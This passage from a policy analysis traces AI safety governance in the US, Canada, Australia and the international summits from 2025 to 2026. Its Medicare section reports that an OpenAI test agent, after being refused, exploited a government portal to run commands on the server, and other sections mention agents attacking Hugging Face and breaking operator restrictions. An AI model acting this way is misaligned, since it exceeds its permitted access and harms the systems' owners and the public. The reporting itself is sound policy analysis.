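Testing continued and probably grew. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government technology publication MeriTalk reported that the new terms reflect Trump administration priorities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards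 to show testers what a model could do without them. Officials from other agencies could take part, and some tests could use classified facilities.

Cooperation with Britain also continued. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had already released the model, so the test does not show that Washington would share access to unreleased American ones.

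The stated purpose changed more than the testing did. CAISI's focus areas, listed in a March 2026 presentation, include spreading AI through the American economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, but none is devoted to safety as such (NIST 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits the body's risk evaluations to "demonstrable risks", such as cyber security and biological and chemical weapons. It also makes staff responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The British institute has no comparable duty to defend its country's companies abroad.

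A consortium of about 280 outside organisations, which NIST had created alongside the institute, dropped "safety" from its title in May 2026. But it kept a task group on bias in generative tools, a subject that Labour had removed from the British institute's remit. This may not mean much in practice, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had never published a record of what the consortium had achieved.

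By October 2026 the government was also working on loss of control, using the term "control incidents". NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover incidents in which an agent breaks through its operator's restrictions without being told to. The agencies advise companies to limit what an agent can reach, be able to shut it down quickly, and assess the risks before a training run begins. In 2025 the phrase "demonstrable risks" had seemed to exclude loss of control, but after the incidents of summer 2026 officials could treat the danger as demonstrated.

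### Trump's own frontier order

Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a category of "covered frontier models" that the government would examine early. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the government and selected operators of critical infrastructure would get limited access before release. The final order gave the government less time than the 90 days in an earlier outline. It explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance, which would require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

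The Congressional Research Service found that some of the tasks in Trump's order resembled those in Biden's. But Biden required companies to report on their own tests, while Trump sought voluntary access to the models. In one respect, officials could learn more under Trump's order, because they would not have to rely on a company's account. However, a company can decline to take part, and nobody can require it to report what it found.

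The administration was still willing to compel companies on national security grounds. In June, for example, it banned foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

### Congress and state AI laws

With no federal AI law, states wrote their own. In May 2025 House Republicans passed, by one vote, a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted the ban removed because it threatened state protections for children and for musicians, whose voices AI can imitate.

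On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort for the ban, voted for removal after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed. The vote overstates the agreement, because some senators who voted for removal still wanted federal law to override state law. But the Republican leadership could not find enough senators willing to defend the ban, although the president's allies had asked for it.

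Republican senators also proposed binding rules. In September 2025 Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in Department of Energy testing before deploying them. This requirement goes further than anything Biden ordered. Hawley had opened an inquiry into Meta the month before, over reports that its guidelines allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier models that would also override some state law.

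These bills show that members of both parties could work on frontier safety. They are weaker evidence about the Republican party as a whole, because a senator can sponsor a strict bill knowing it won't reach a vote.

After the Senate refused to limit state AI laws, Trump tried to do so through the executive branch. On 11 December 2025, after a further attempt in Congress had failed, he signed the order that the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The text in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025) also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission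 to explain when its own rules against deception override them.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depended on the courts, the agencies' existing powers and whether states would risk losing federal money. California was an obvious target because in September 2025 it had required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Without a federal statute, weakening state laws would also weaken the country's strongest binding rules on frontier AI.

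### Voters in the two parties

Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to worry about AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Gallup asked about 3,100 adults in spring 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said it should.

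However, in another Pew survey from 2025, more than half of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with little more than a third of Democrats. This may largely reflect who was president, since voters often trust the government more when their own party runs it. The gap could therefore reverse after the next presidential election even if views of AI stay the same.

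Concern remained high in 2026. A Quinnipiac University poll, cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, found that 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails, a majority that probably included many Republicans, and that 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Data centres divided each party internally. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reported in August that the Democratic governor of New York, Kathy Hochul, had imposed a one-year pause on new data centres, while a progressive state senator in her party wanted a longer one. On the right, Humans First, a group led by a veteran of the Tea Party movement, protested against data centres, but sources close to the administration denied that the group had any influence in the administration. Axios did not expect clean Republican and Democratic platforms on AI before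 the elections.

### Guardrails, "Super Intelligence" and the White House accord

Trump's own language hardened in September 2026, as criticism of the industry grew. He wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". At the United Nations the same month, he rejected international control of AI. In a sense, Trump was claiming to be better at safety than the Democrats, as a leader who treated it as a valence issue might, but he offered himself as the safeguard.

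On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss AI's risks. Hours later he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the companies signed a separate accord. The testing institute then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years.

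Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

An outside audit is useful because company staff have reasons to play down faults in their own models. But unlike the EU's voluntary code of practice, the accord is not backed by legislation. Trump had accepted that frontier AI needs controls, as long as the companies ran them.

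### What the midterm elections changed

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to the Associated Press count in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Their majorities will let them investigate the administration, block nominees and bargain over spending. In Texas the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centres, defeated Governor Greg Abbott.

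How much AI contributed to the Republican defeat in the 2026 midterms is unclear. An NBC exit poll, reported by International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026), found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on whether officials should test frontier models. Casey Newton's analysis, summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), also attributed the defeat to high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

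Those measures restricted data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautioned that 21 of them were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules. The measures are good evidence of local opposition to data centres but provide little evidence about frontier AI safety.

The election changed no federal rule, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, but it changed what politicians and companies expected. Hashim predicted that a law requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models would pass in the first months of 2027. He estimated that the Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and so need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes, and Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could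 reshape the political landscape for AI*, stressed that Trump keeps his veto. Hashim thought Trump might sign anyway, because he hates losing and companies were softening their opposition.

Other observers expected less. International Business Times Australia cited a forecast in TIME that sweeping federal regulation would not come soon, and another in The Washington Post that Democrats would begin with investigations. Newton recalled that Congress had spent years arguing about social media after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation. Companies were already adjusting in November. Meta was reportedly building a bipartisan team to improve its relations with Democrats, and OpenAI planned to rebrand data centres as "AI compute campuses".

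### The presidency, the parties and the voters

By late 2026, AI safety policy had polarized mainly at the presidential level. Biden and Trump took opposite positions on whether the federal government should compel frontier developers to report to it, and Trump later attacked state rules as well. They were much closer on testing, and Trump's officials signed agreements with more companies than Biden's had.

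The parties in Congress were only partly polarized on AI. House Republicans voted for the moratorium on state laws and Democrats opposed it, but almost no senator defended it, and the main frontier bills had sponsors from both parties. Voters were hardly polarized on the risks of AI or the need for rules, though they disagreed about whether to trust the government with those rules. Congress has not yet held a recorded vote on compulsory testing. If the Democrats pass a testing bill in 2027 and Trump vetoes it, Republican members will have to choose between the president and a policy that most of their own voters seem to favour.

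## Canada and Australia: binding rules dropped without a change of ruling party, 2022 to 2026

Canada and Australia both planned binding rules on AI and then dropped them without a change of ruling party. In Canada, a Liberal bill died in January 2025 when Justin Trudeau resigned, and his Liberal successor, Mark Carney, did not bring it back. In Australia, Anthony Albanese's Labor government proposed mandatory rules in 2024, won re-election in May 2025 and dropped the rules that December. Both governments nevertheless each set up and funded an AI safety institute.

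### What Canada's AI bill would have done

Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. AIDA was one of three proposed laws in Bill C-27. Another would have replaced Canada's privacy rules for companies, and the third would have created a tribunal to hear privacy cases and impose penalties.

AIDA would have required companies to reduce the risks of harm and biased output from "high-impact" AI systems. The minister could have ordered companies to produce their records, according to the official summary in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). AIDA would also have made it illegal to offer a system whose use caused serious harm to individuals. The law firm Blakes noted that a new AI and Data Commissioner would help the minister enforce the act, and that the bill did not define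 "high-impact".

The original text dealt with uses of AI and had no special rules for general-purpose models. On 28 November 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, sent the House of Commons industry committee amendments that added duties covering these models and strengthened the commissioner's role. The amended bill, reproduced in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), described a general-purpose system as one designed for many fields and purposes, including some its makers had not foreseen.

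These amendments were the closest Canada came to a law on frontier AI, but the amended bill defined harm as injury, damage to property or economic loss suffered by an individual. That definition suits unfair recruitment software better than a model that could help someone attack a power grid, although such an attack would also harm individuals.

### How the bill stalled in committee

The Liberals had no majority in the House, so they needed help from at least one other party. On 24 April 2023 members passed the bill at second reading, the vote on its general principles, and voted separately on the AI part. openparliament.ca's computer-generated summary of the debate gives the parties' positions:

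| Party | Position on the AI part of the bill |
|---|---|
| Liberal | In favour; rules would reduce bias and other harms while supporting responsible development |
| Conservative | Needed a complete rewrite and its own bill; gave the minister too much power and lacked independent oversight |
| New Democratic Party (NDP) | Send to committee, but vote on it separately |
| Bloc Québécois | Supported the principle, but preferred two bills |
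| Green | Might need separate study because of unintended consequences |

Such a summary can contain mistakes, but the parties' later actions are consistent with it. In a June 2023 debate recorded on openparliament.ca, the Conservative Rick Perkins spoke for a motion to split the bill into three. That November the Conservatives called AIDA weak and outdated, according to another of the site's computer-generated summaries. So they objected partly that the law would do too little, although members who mainly wanted delay could make the same objection.

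The committee worked slowly. When it was discussing clause 2 in April 2024, the chair warned that 155 more amendments to that clause were waiting, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. A Liberal member, Ryan Turnbull, said that Perkins's questions looked "very much like a filibuster", an attempt to block the bill by talking. The NDP's Brian Masse later accused the Liberals of filibustering their own bill because they no longer knew what to do with it.

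Much of the argument was about privacy. The Conservatives and the NDP both opposed the new tribunal because they wanted to leave more power with Canada's independent Privacy Commissioner. AIDA could not pass until the committee settled this dispute, which had little to do with AI. Labour created a similar obstacle in Britain when it decided to combine frontier safety with copyright.

On 10 December 2024 Masse asked the House to let the committee separate the privacy laws from AIDA. In the debate (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, 2024), he said the bill had drawn more than 240 amendments and that the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and civil liberties groups also wanted it split. He complained that Champagne had first given the committee ideas instead of legal text. Champagne supplied the full text of his AI amendments in November 2023, but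 Masse said Champagne had promised further changes and never delivered them.

Masse also quoted the researcher Andrew Clement, who thought the government had written AIDA "too hastily" and skipped the usual public consultation. Lawyers writing on Mondaq made the same criticism and recalled that many people were surprised to find an AI law inside a privacy bill. The Liberals opposed Masse's motion, defending a single bill and pointing to their investments in AI safety.

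Four weeks later, on 6 January 2025, Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued. *What's Next After AIDA?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, explains that AIDA lapsed without a final vote because prorogation ends any unfinished government bill. The bill had already spent 20 months in committee, and its future was doubtful even before Trudeau resigned.

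### Carney's lighter approach

The bill died when Parliament was prorogued, and Carney decided not to revive it. After the April 2025 election he appointed Evan Solomon, a former journalist, as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon wanted any regulation to be "light, tight, and right" to avoid driving away companies and capital, according to Unpublished's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*. Carney's decision not to revive AIDA is better evidence of the Liberals' preferences than the bill's death, which was a side effect of Trudeau's departure.

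The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government opened in November 2024, continued under his successor. Solomon's office told Global News that the institute gives guidance to policymakers. Ministers could run it without AIDA because it relied on cooperation and had no power over companies.

Solomon promised a national AI strategy by the end of 2025, but it was not released until 4 June 2026. He had first signalled a focus on wider use of AI, but experts told The Canadian Press that public discussion had since shifted towards safety and social effects, according to CFJC Today's *Solomon says delayed federal AI strategy coming soon* (2026). In the strategy, *AI for All*, the government promised to make security and safety "paramount", partly through new privacy and online safety laws, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial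 Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

The government's spending reflects different priorities. The strategy began with C$2.7 billion, and the institute received C$50 million, less than 2% as much. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that the government planned to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models. It also lists a larger safety investment than the institute's. Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit where Yoshua Bengio is trying to develop AI that is safe by design.

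The new bills also differ from AIDA in how they protect people. Bill C-34, an online safety bill, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for users in crisis. In Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step, provided that the detailed rules are good. The government expected setting up the regulator to take 18 months after the bill passed.

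The proposed Canadian Digital Safety Commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). Solomon spoke of "billions of dollars in fines", but at 3% only a company with very large revenues could face fines of that size. The commission's powers would be far stronger than those of Canada's existing privacy regulator. Officials could penalize a company for how its chatbot treats a teenager, but neither bill as described would require a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

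### Canadian Conservatives and the cross-party campaign

The Conservatives' clearest record on AI regulation under Pierre Poilievre is their opposition to AIDA. They objected to the bill's design and the power it gave ministers, and called for a separate law. Their stated objections are consistent with either a tougher law with an independent regulator or a shorter law, so the party could support or oppose future rules for frontier AI without contradicting itself.

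Some Conservative MPs have gone much further as individuals by signing a statement that calls on Canada to negotiate a verified international ban on developing superintelligence. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that could escape human oversight and compromise national security. Control AI, the pressure group behind the British parliamentary campaign, collected the signatures.

Four Conservative MPs, William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen, signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. The Liberal signatories include Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, both former cabinet ministers. Martin Champoux signed for all the Bloc Québécois MPs, and no other party in the House signed as a group. Several senators from different groups also signed.

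The list's signatories want a ban, whereas AIDA would only have required companies to manage risks. They remain a small part of Parliament, and an MP risks little by signing, since Canada would have to persuade other countries before any ban took effect. Control AI says it has briefed more than 120 MPs and senators, so most of those it met had not signed the published list.

Parliamentary committees have formally taken up the issue. Gabriel Alfour, who helped found Control AI, gave evidence to the House ethics committee, chaired by the Conservative John Brassard, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. In the Senate, the law professor Emily Laidlaw told a committee that Canada needed to update its laws for AI, according to the Senate of Canada. The human rights committee opened a separate study of AI's effects on rights and economic security. These inquiries can keep members of several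 parties informed, but only the government is likely to get a major AI bill through Parliament.

### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Labor's plan for binding rules in Australia never became a bill. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. These organisations would have had to manage risks, test systems before and after release, keep people in control, tell users when they were dealing with AI and let them challenge its decisions. Other guardrails covered data, record-keeping and outside checks on compliance. The proposal also treated the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk, because nobody could foresee all their uses. The government published a voluntary version of the guardrails at the same time.

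After Labor was re-elected with a larger majority, Tim Ayres replaced Husic. On 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan without the mandatory guardrails. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reported that business had got what it wanted, while the government tried to meet the unions' demand that workers be central to the introduction of AI.

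Ministers argued that existing laws were strong enough and that they could fix particular gaps as they appeared. This argument has some merit for ordinary uses of AI, such as a bank's loan software, which consumer, privacy and discrimination laws already cover. As in Japan, the argument is weaker for a dangerous frontier model that has not yet hurt anyone.

The law firm Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* describes the resulting approach as "light touch", with three goals: capturing the opportunity, spreading the benefits and keeping Australia safe. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision to drop binding rules "a major reversal" but thought it consistent with the plan's economic aims. The main reasons for the decision were probably that businesses wanted fewer duties and the government wanted investment.

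Albanese's Labor government could probably have passed guardrails if his cabinet had still wanted them. Labor had a large majority in the lower house, and with the Greens it had enough Senate votes to pass a law without the Coalition, the alliance of the centre-right Liberal and National parties. Trudeau's government, by contrast, was a minority and had to bargain over AIDA.

### A safety institute in place of the guardrails

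On 25 November 2025, a week before the plan appeared, the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute. It would test advanced systems, work with existing regulators and join the international network of such institutes, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The government gave it A$30 million and placed it inside the industry department.

Ministers also abandoned a planned permanent advisory body of outside experts, although the 2024 budget had included money for it. Startup Daily interpreted the institute as a shift from formal outside oversight to technical expertise inside government. Officials who can test a model may learn more than a committee that meets a few times a year, but outsiders can criticise a minister in public more easily than civil servants can.

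Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) noted in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that the institute was still recruiting staff in March 2026, and they doubted whether the government's safety plan was sufficient. Three months later, an AI agent broke into an Australian government system.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a Medicare portal that researchers use to look up statistics. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system.

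The portal also refused some of the agent's requests. The agent then found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

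The government did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it in August, while reviewing past tests after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and reported it about four weeks later. Papers that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show how slowly the news then travelled:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date |
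| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, rate its impact "low" and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefs advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services |
| 19 September | Gallagher's team informs the prime minister's office, and the AI Safety Institute also learns of the breach |
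| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

The safety institute was brought in late. On 19 September someone in Gallagher's office asked the agency's head of cyber security whether he had involved the institute. He said he had not, because his staff had concentrated on confirming and containing the breach. The minister's representative suggested telling the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency had reasonably first called its own technical staff and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. But officials evidently had no routine for involving the institute, which was supposed to understand how AI agents behave.

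### What the inquiries and parties wanted

Albanese said the breach was unacceptable and that OpenAI had taken too long to report it. He ordered a forensic investigation and an urgent review of the government's procedures. Gallagher asked officials to move the portal's data to a newer, safer site.

At a hearing on 6 October, Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chaired parliament's joint select committee on AI, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even if it had only partial information. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company knew of no similar incidents involving Australian government sites.

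The government was considering a duty on companies to report AI-related cyber incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one, which made reporting the easiest new rule to agree on. The duty would require companies to disclose breaches without changing how they test agents beforehand. Kwon also promised more monitoring during model training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), but that commitment was voluntary.

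The Greens wanted broader rules. Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who chaired a separate Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear and discuss "effective, lasting regulation", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Senator Fatima Payman, who had left Labor in 2024, requested the papers that revealed the nine-day delay.

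The Coalition had set out a more cautious position before the breach. Its members on a Senate inquiry into AI in 2024 wanted any framework to protect cyber security, intellectual property and national security without holding back jobs and productivity. A duty to report breaches fits that position more easily than general guardrails for business do.

### Why the institutes outlasted the rules

A minister can create a safety institute inside a department at modest cost and without asking companies to do anything they dislike. Binding rules need a bill, parliamentary time and a government willing to annoy companies whose investment it wants. The same governing party can therefore increase its support for an institute while abandoning the rules that would have given the institute's findings legal force, as the Canadian Liberals and Australian Labor both did.

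The Canadian and Australian institutes could not fully replace the binding rules. If the British AI minister was right that only the UK and the United States could test closed models before release, these institutes lacked the access that made voluntary testing valuable in Britain.

The dropped rules might not have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because they were designed for Australian businesses and the agent was an unreleased model in a test run by an American company. But the breach weakened the government's claim that existing law was sufficient, since in October officials were still working out whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law. It also gave Labor a reason to return to legislation, and by the end of November the government planned to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

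Canada concentrated on international rules instead. Carney supported the Norwegian and Finnish initiative for an international AI institution and proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the body that monitors risks in global finance. In September Solomon described it as an organisation that would evaluate models before release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and the funding for Bengio (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

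On 3 December 2026, days after a cyber-attack on federal systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, Solomon gave the Canadian institute another C$2 million for research on cyber defence. He called the proposed board urgent but would not confirm that it would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Canada's chatbot rules were still proposals, and the country had no binding law on frontier models.

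## How parties of left and right converged on growth, 2025

In 2025, while the Canadian Liberals and Australian Labor were giving up their binding rules, governments further left and right also put investment in AI ahead of new duties on developers. They included Labour in Britain, Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats in Germany and Lee Jae-myung's Democratic Party in South Korea. The change is easiest to follow in the statements that governments signed at the international AI summits, which began in 2023 as talks about safety.

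### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In the Bletchley Declaration, countries warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". They were especially concerned about cyber security and biotechnology, and planned further "AI Safety Summits".

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most precise wording on severe risk in the series. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. They agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it could help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals for the thresholds at which such risks become severe before the following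 summit in France. They also accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks in their own countries.

In a separate declaration at Seoul, a smaller group of leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals and already called the French meeting the "AI Action Summit". Donald Trump did not win the presidency until that November, so France's change of emphasis can't have been a response to his victory.

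The Paris summit of February 2025 was much larger and more commercial than the Bletchley summit. More than 1,000 people attended, compared with 100 at Bletchley, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was there, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that companies and researchers had to use hotels around the city to present their work on safety and security threats. The organisers gave the new International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, a back room.

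Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Paris declaration. They promised AI that was "safe" and "secure and trustworthy", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But the practical steps that CSIS lists are a platform for public-interest AI, more work on AI's environmental impact and a network to study its effects on jobs, and they do not include the thresholds from Seoul.

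India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts the summit's emphasis on development and economic growth with the earlier focus on frontier risks. Eighty-seven countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration (Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). On security, they agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and they favoured voluntary measures led by industry. They did not name weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control.

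### Counting words in the declarations

All nine governments compared in the earlier sections signed the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial and New Delhi texts. Word counts are hard to compare between national AI strategies, which vary widely in length and purpose, but left-led and right-led governments signed identical wording in these declarations. Readers can repeat the count by removing titles, headings and lists of signatories from the three published texts and searching for each word on its own, so that "safe" and "cybersecurity" do not count.

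| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Growth | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sovereignty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adoption | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Some of these uses have little to do with AI risk. The only "security" at Bletchley is food security, and of the six in Seoul, one refers to the UN Security Council and another to food and energy supplies. The Seoul text is also the longest, which raises its totals, but length can't explain why "safety" disappears in New Delhi. Neither "security" nor "growth" replaced it there, although "adoption", which governments usually want for the sake of growth, became common.

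Between Bletchley and New Delhi, four of the nine countries changed their ruling party. Britain and South Korea moved from right to left, while the United States and Germany moved from left to right, and all four endorsed both texts. Party therefore made no visible difference to what governments were willing to sign. But the host strongly influences a summit's wording, and India wanted to discuss development. Governments also risk almost nothing by endorsing a declaration with no obligations.

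National plans are better evidence of priorities, and they show a similar pattern. Lee governs from the left and Merz from the centre-right, but their plans, like the Canadian Liberals' strategy, focus mainly on developing and using AI.

### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris declaration, but for different reasons. A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough on national security. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber security. Five months later, the Labour minister Twycross (2025) repeated these objections in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and said the government still intended to introduce AI legislation.

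The Trump administration gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette. It reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to a RUSI commentary, The Times reported that American officials had also insisted on leaving out existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Judging by their stated or reported positions, Britain wanted the declaration to include more about AI's dangers, while the United States wanted less.

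JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He warned governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said that America "cannot and will not accept that", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

There are reasons to doubt Downing Street's denial that Britain was following Washington ("This isn't about the US"). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to identify anything in the declaration that the government could disagree with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign it as a way to keep working closely with American partners. Trump had also just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect Britain.

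A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention national security and relies on voluntary arrangements. Britain's two objections in Paris applied at least as strongly to this text, but this time the United States signed too. This suggests that Britain had refused to sign in Paris partly because it did not want to stand apart from Washington, although the government may have expected less from a summit about development.

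### The network of institutes changes its name

Nine countries and the European Commission founded an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They planned to work together on research, testing and guidance, and to include countries at every level of development. Their mission statement, in ISED Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), contains the word "safety" 15 times by the same counting method.

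After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and uses "safety" only in the old name. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, presented the network's work as a way to build trust, which he called the foundation of progress.

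When the network changed its name, Britain and the United States, which had the best-equipped institutes, had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, so the old title no longer described the network's leading members. No public evidence shows that Washington demanded the change.

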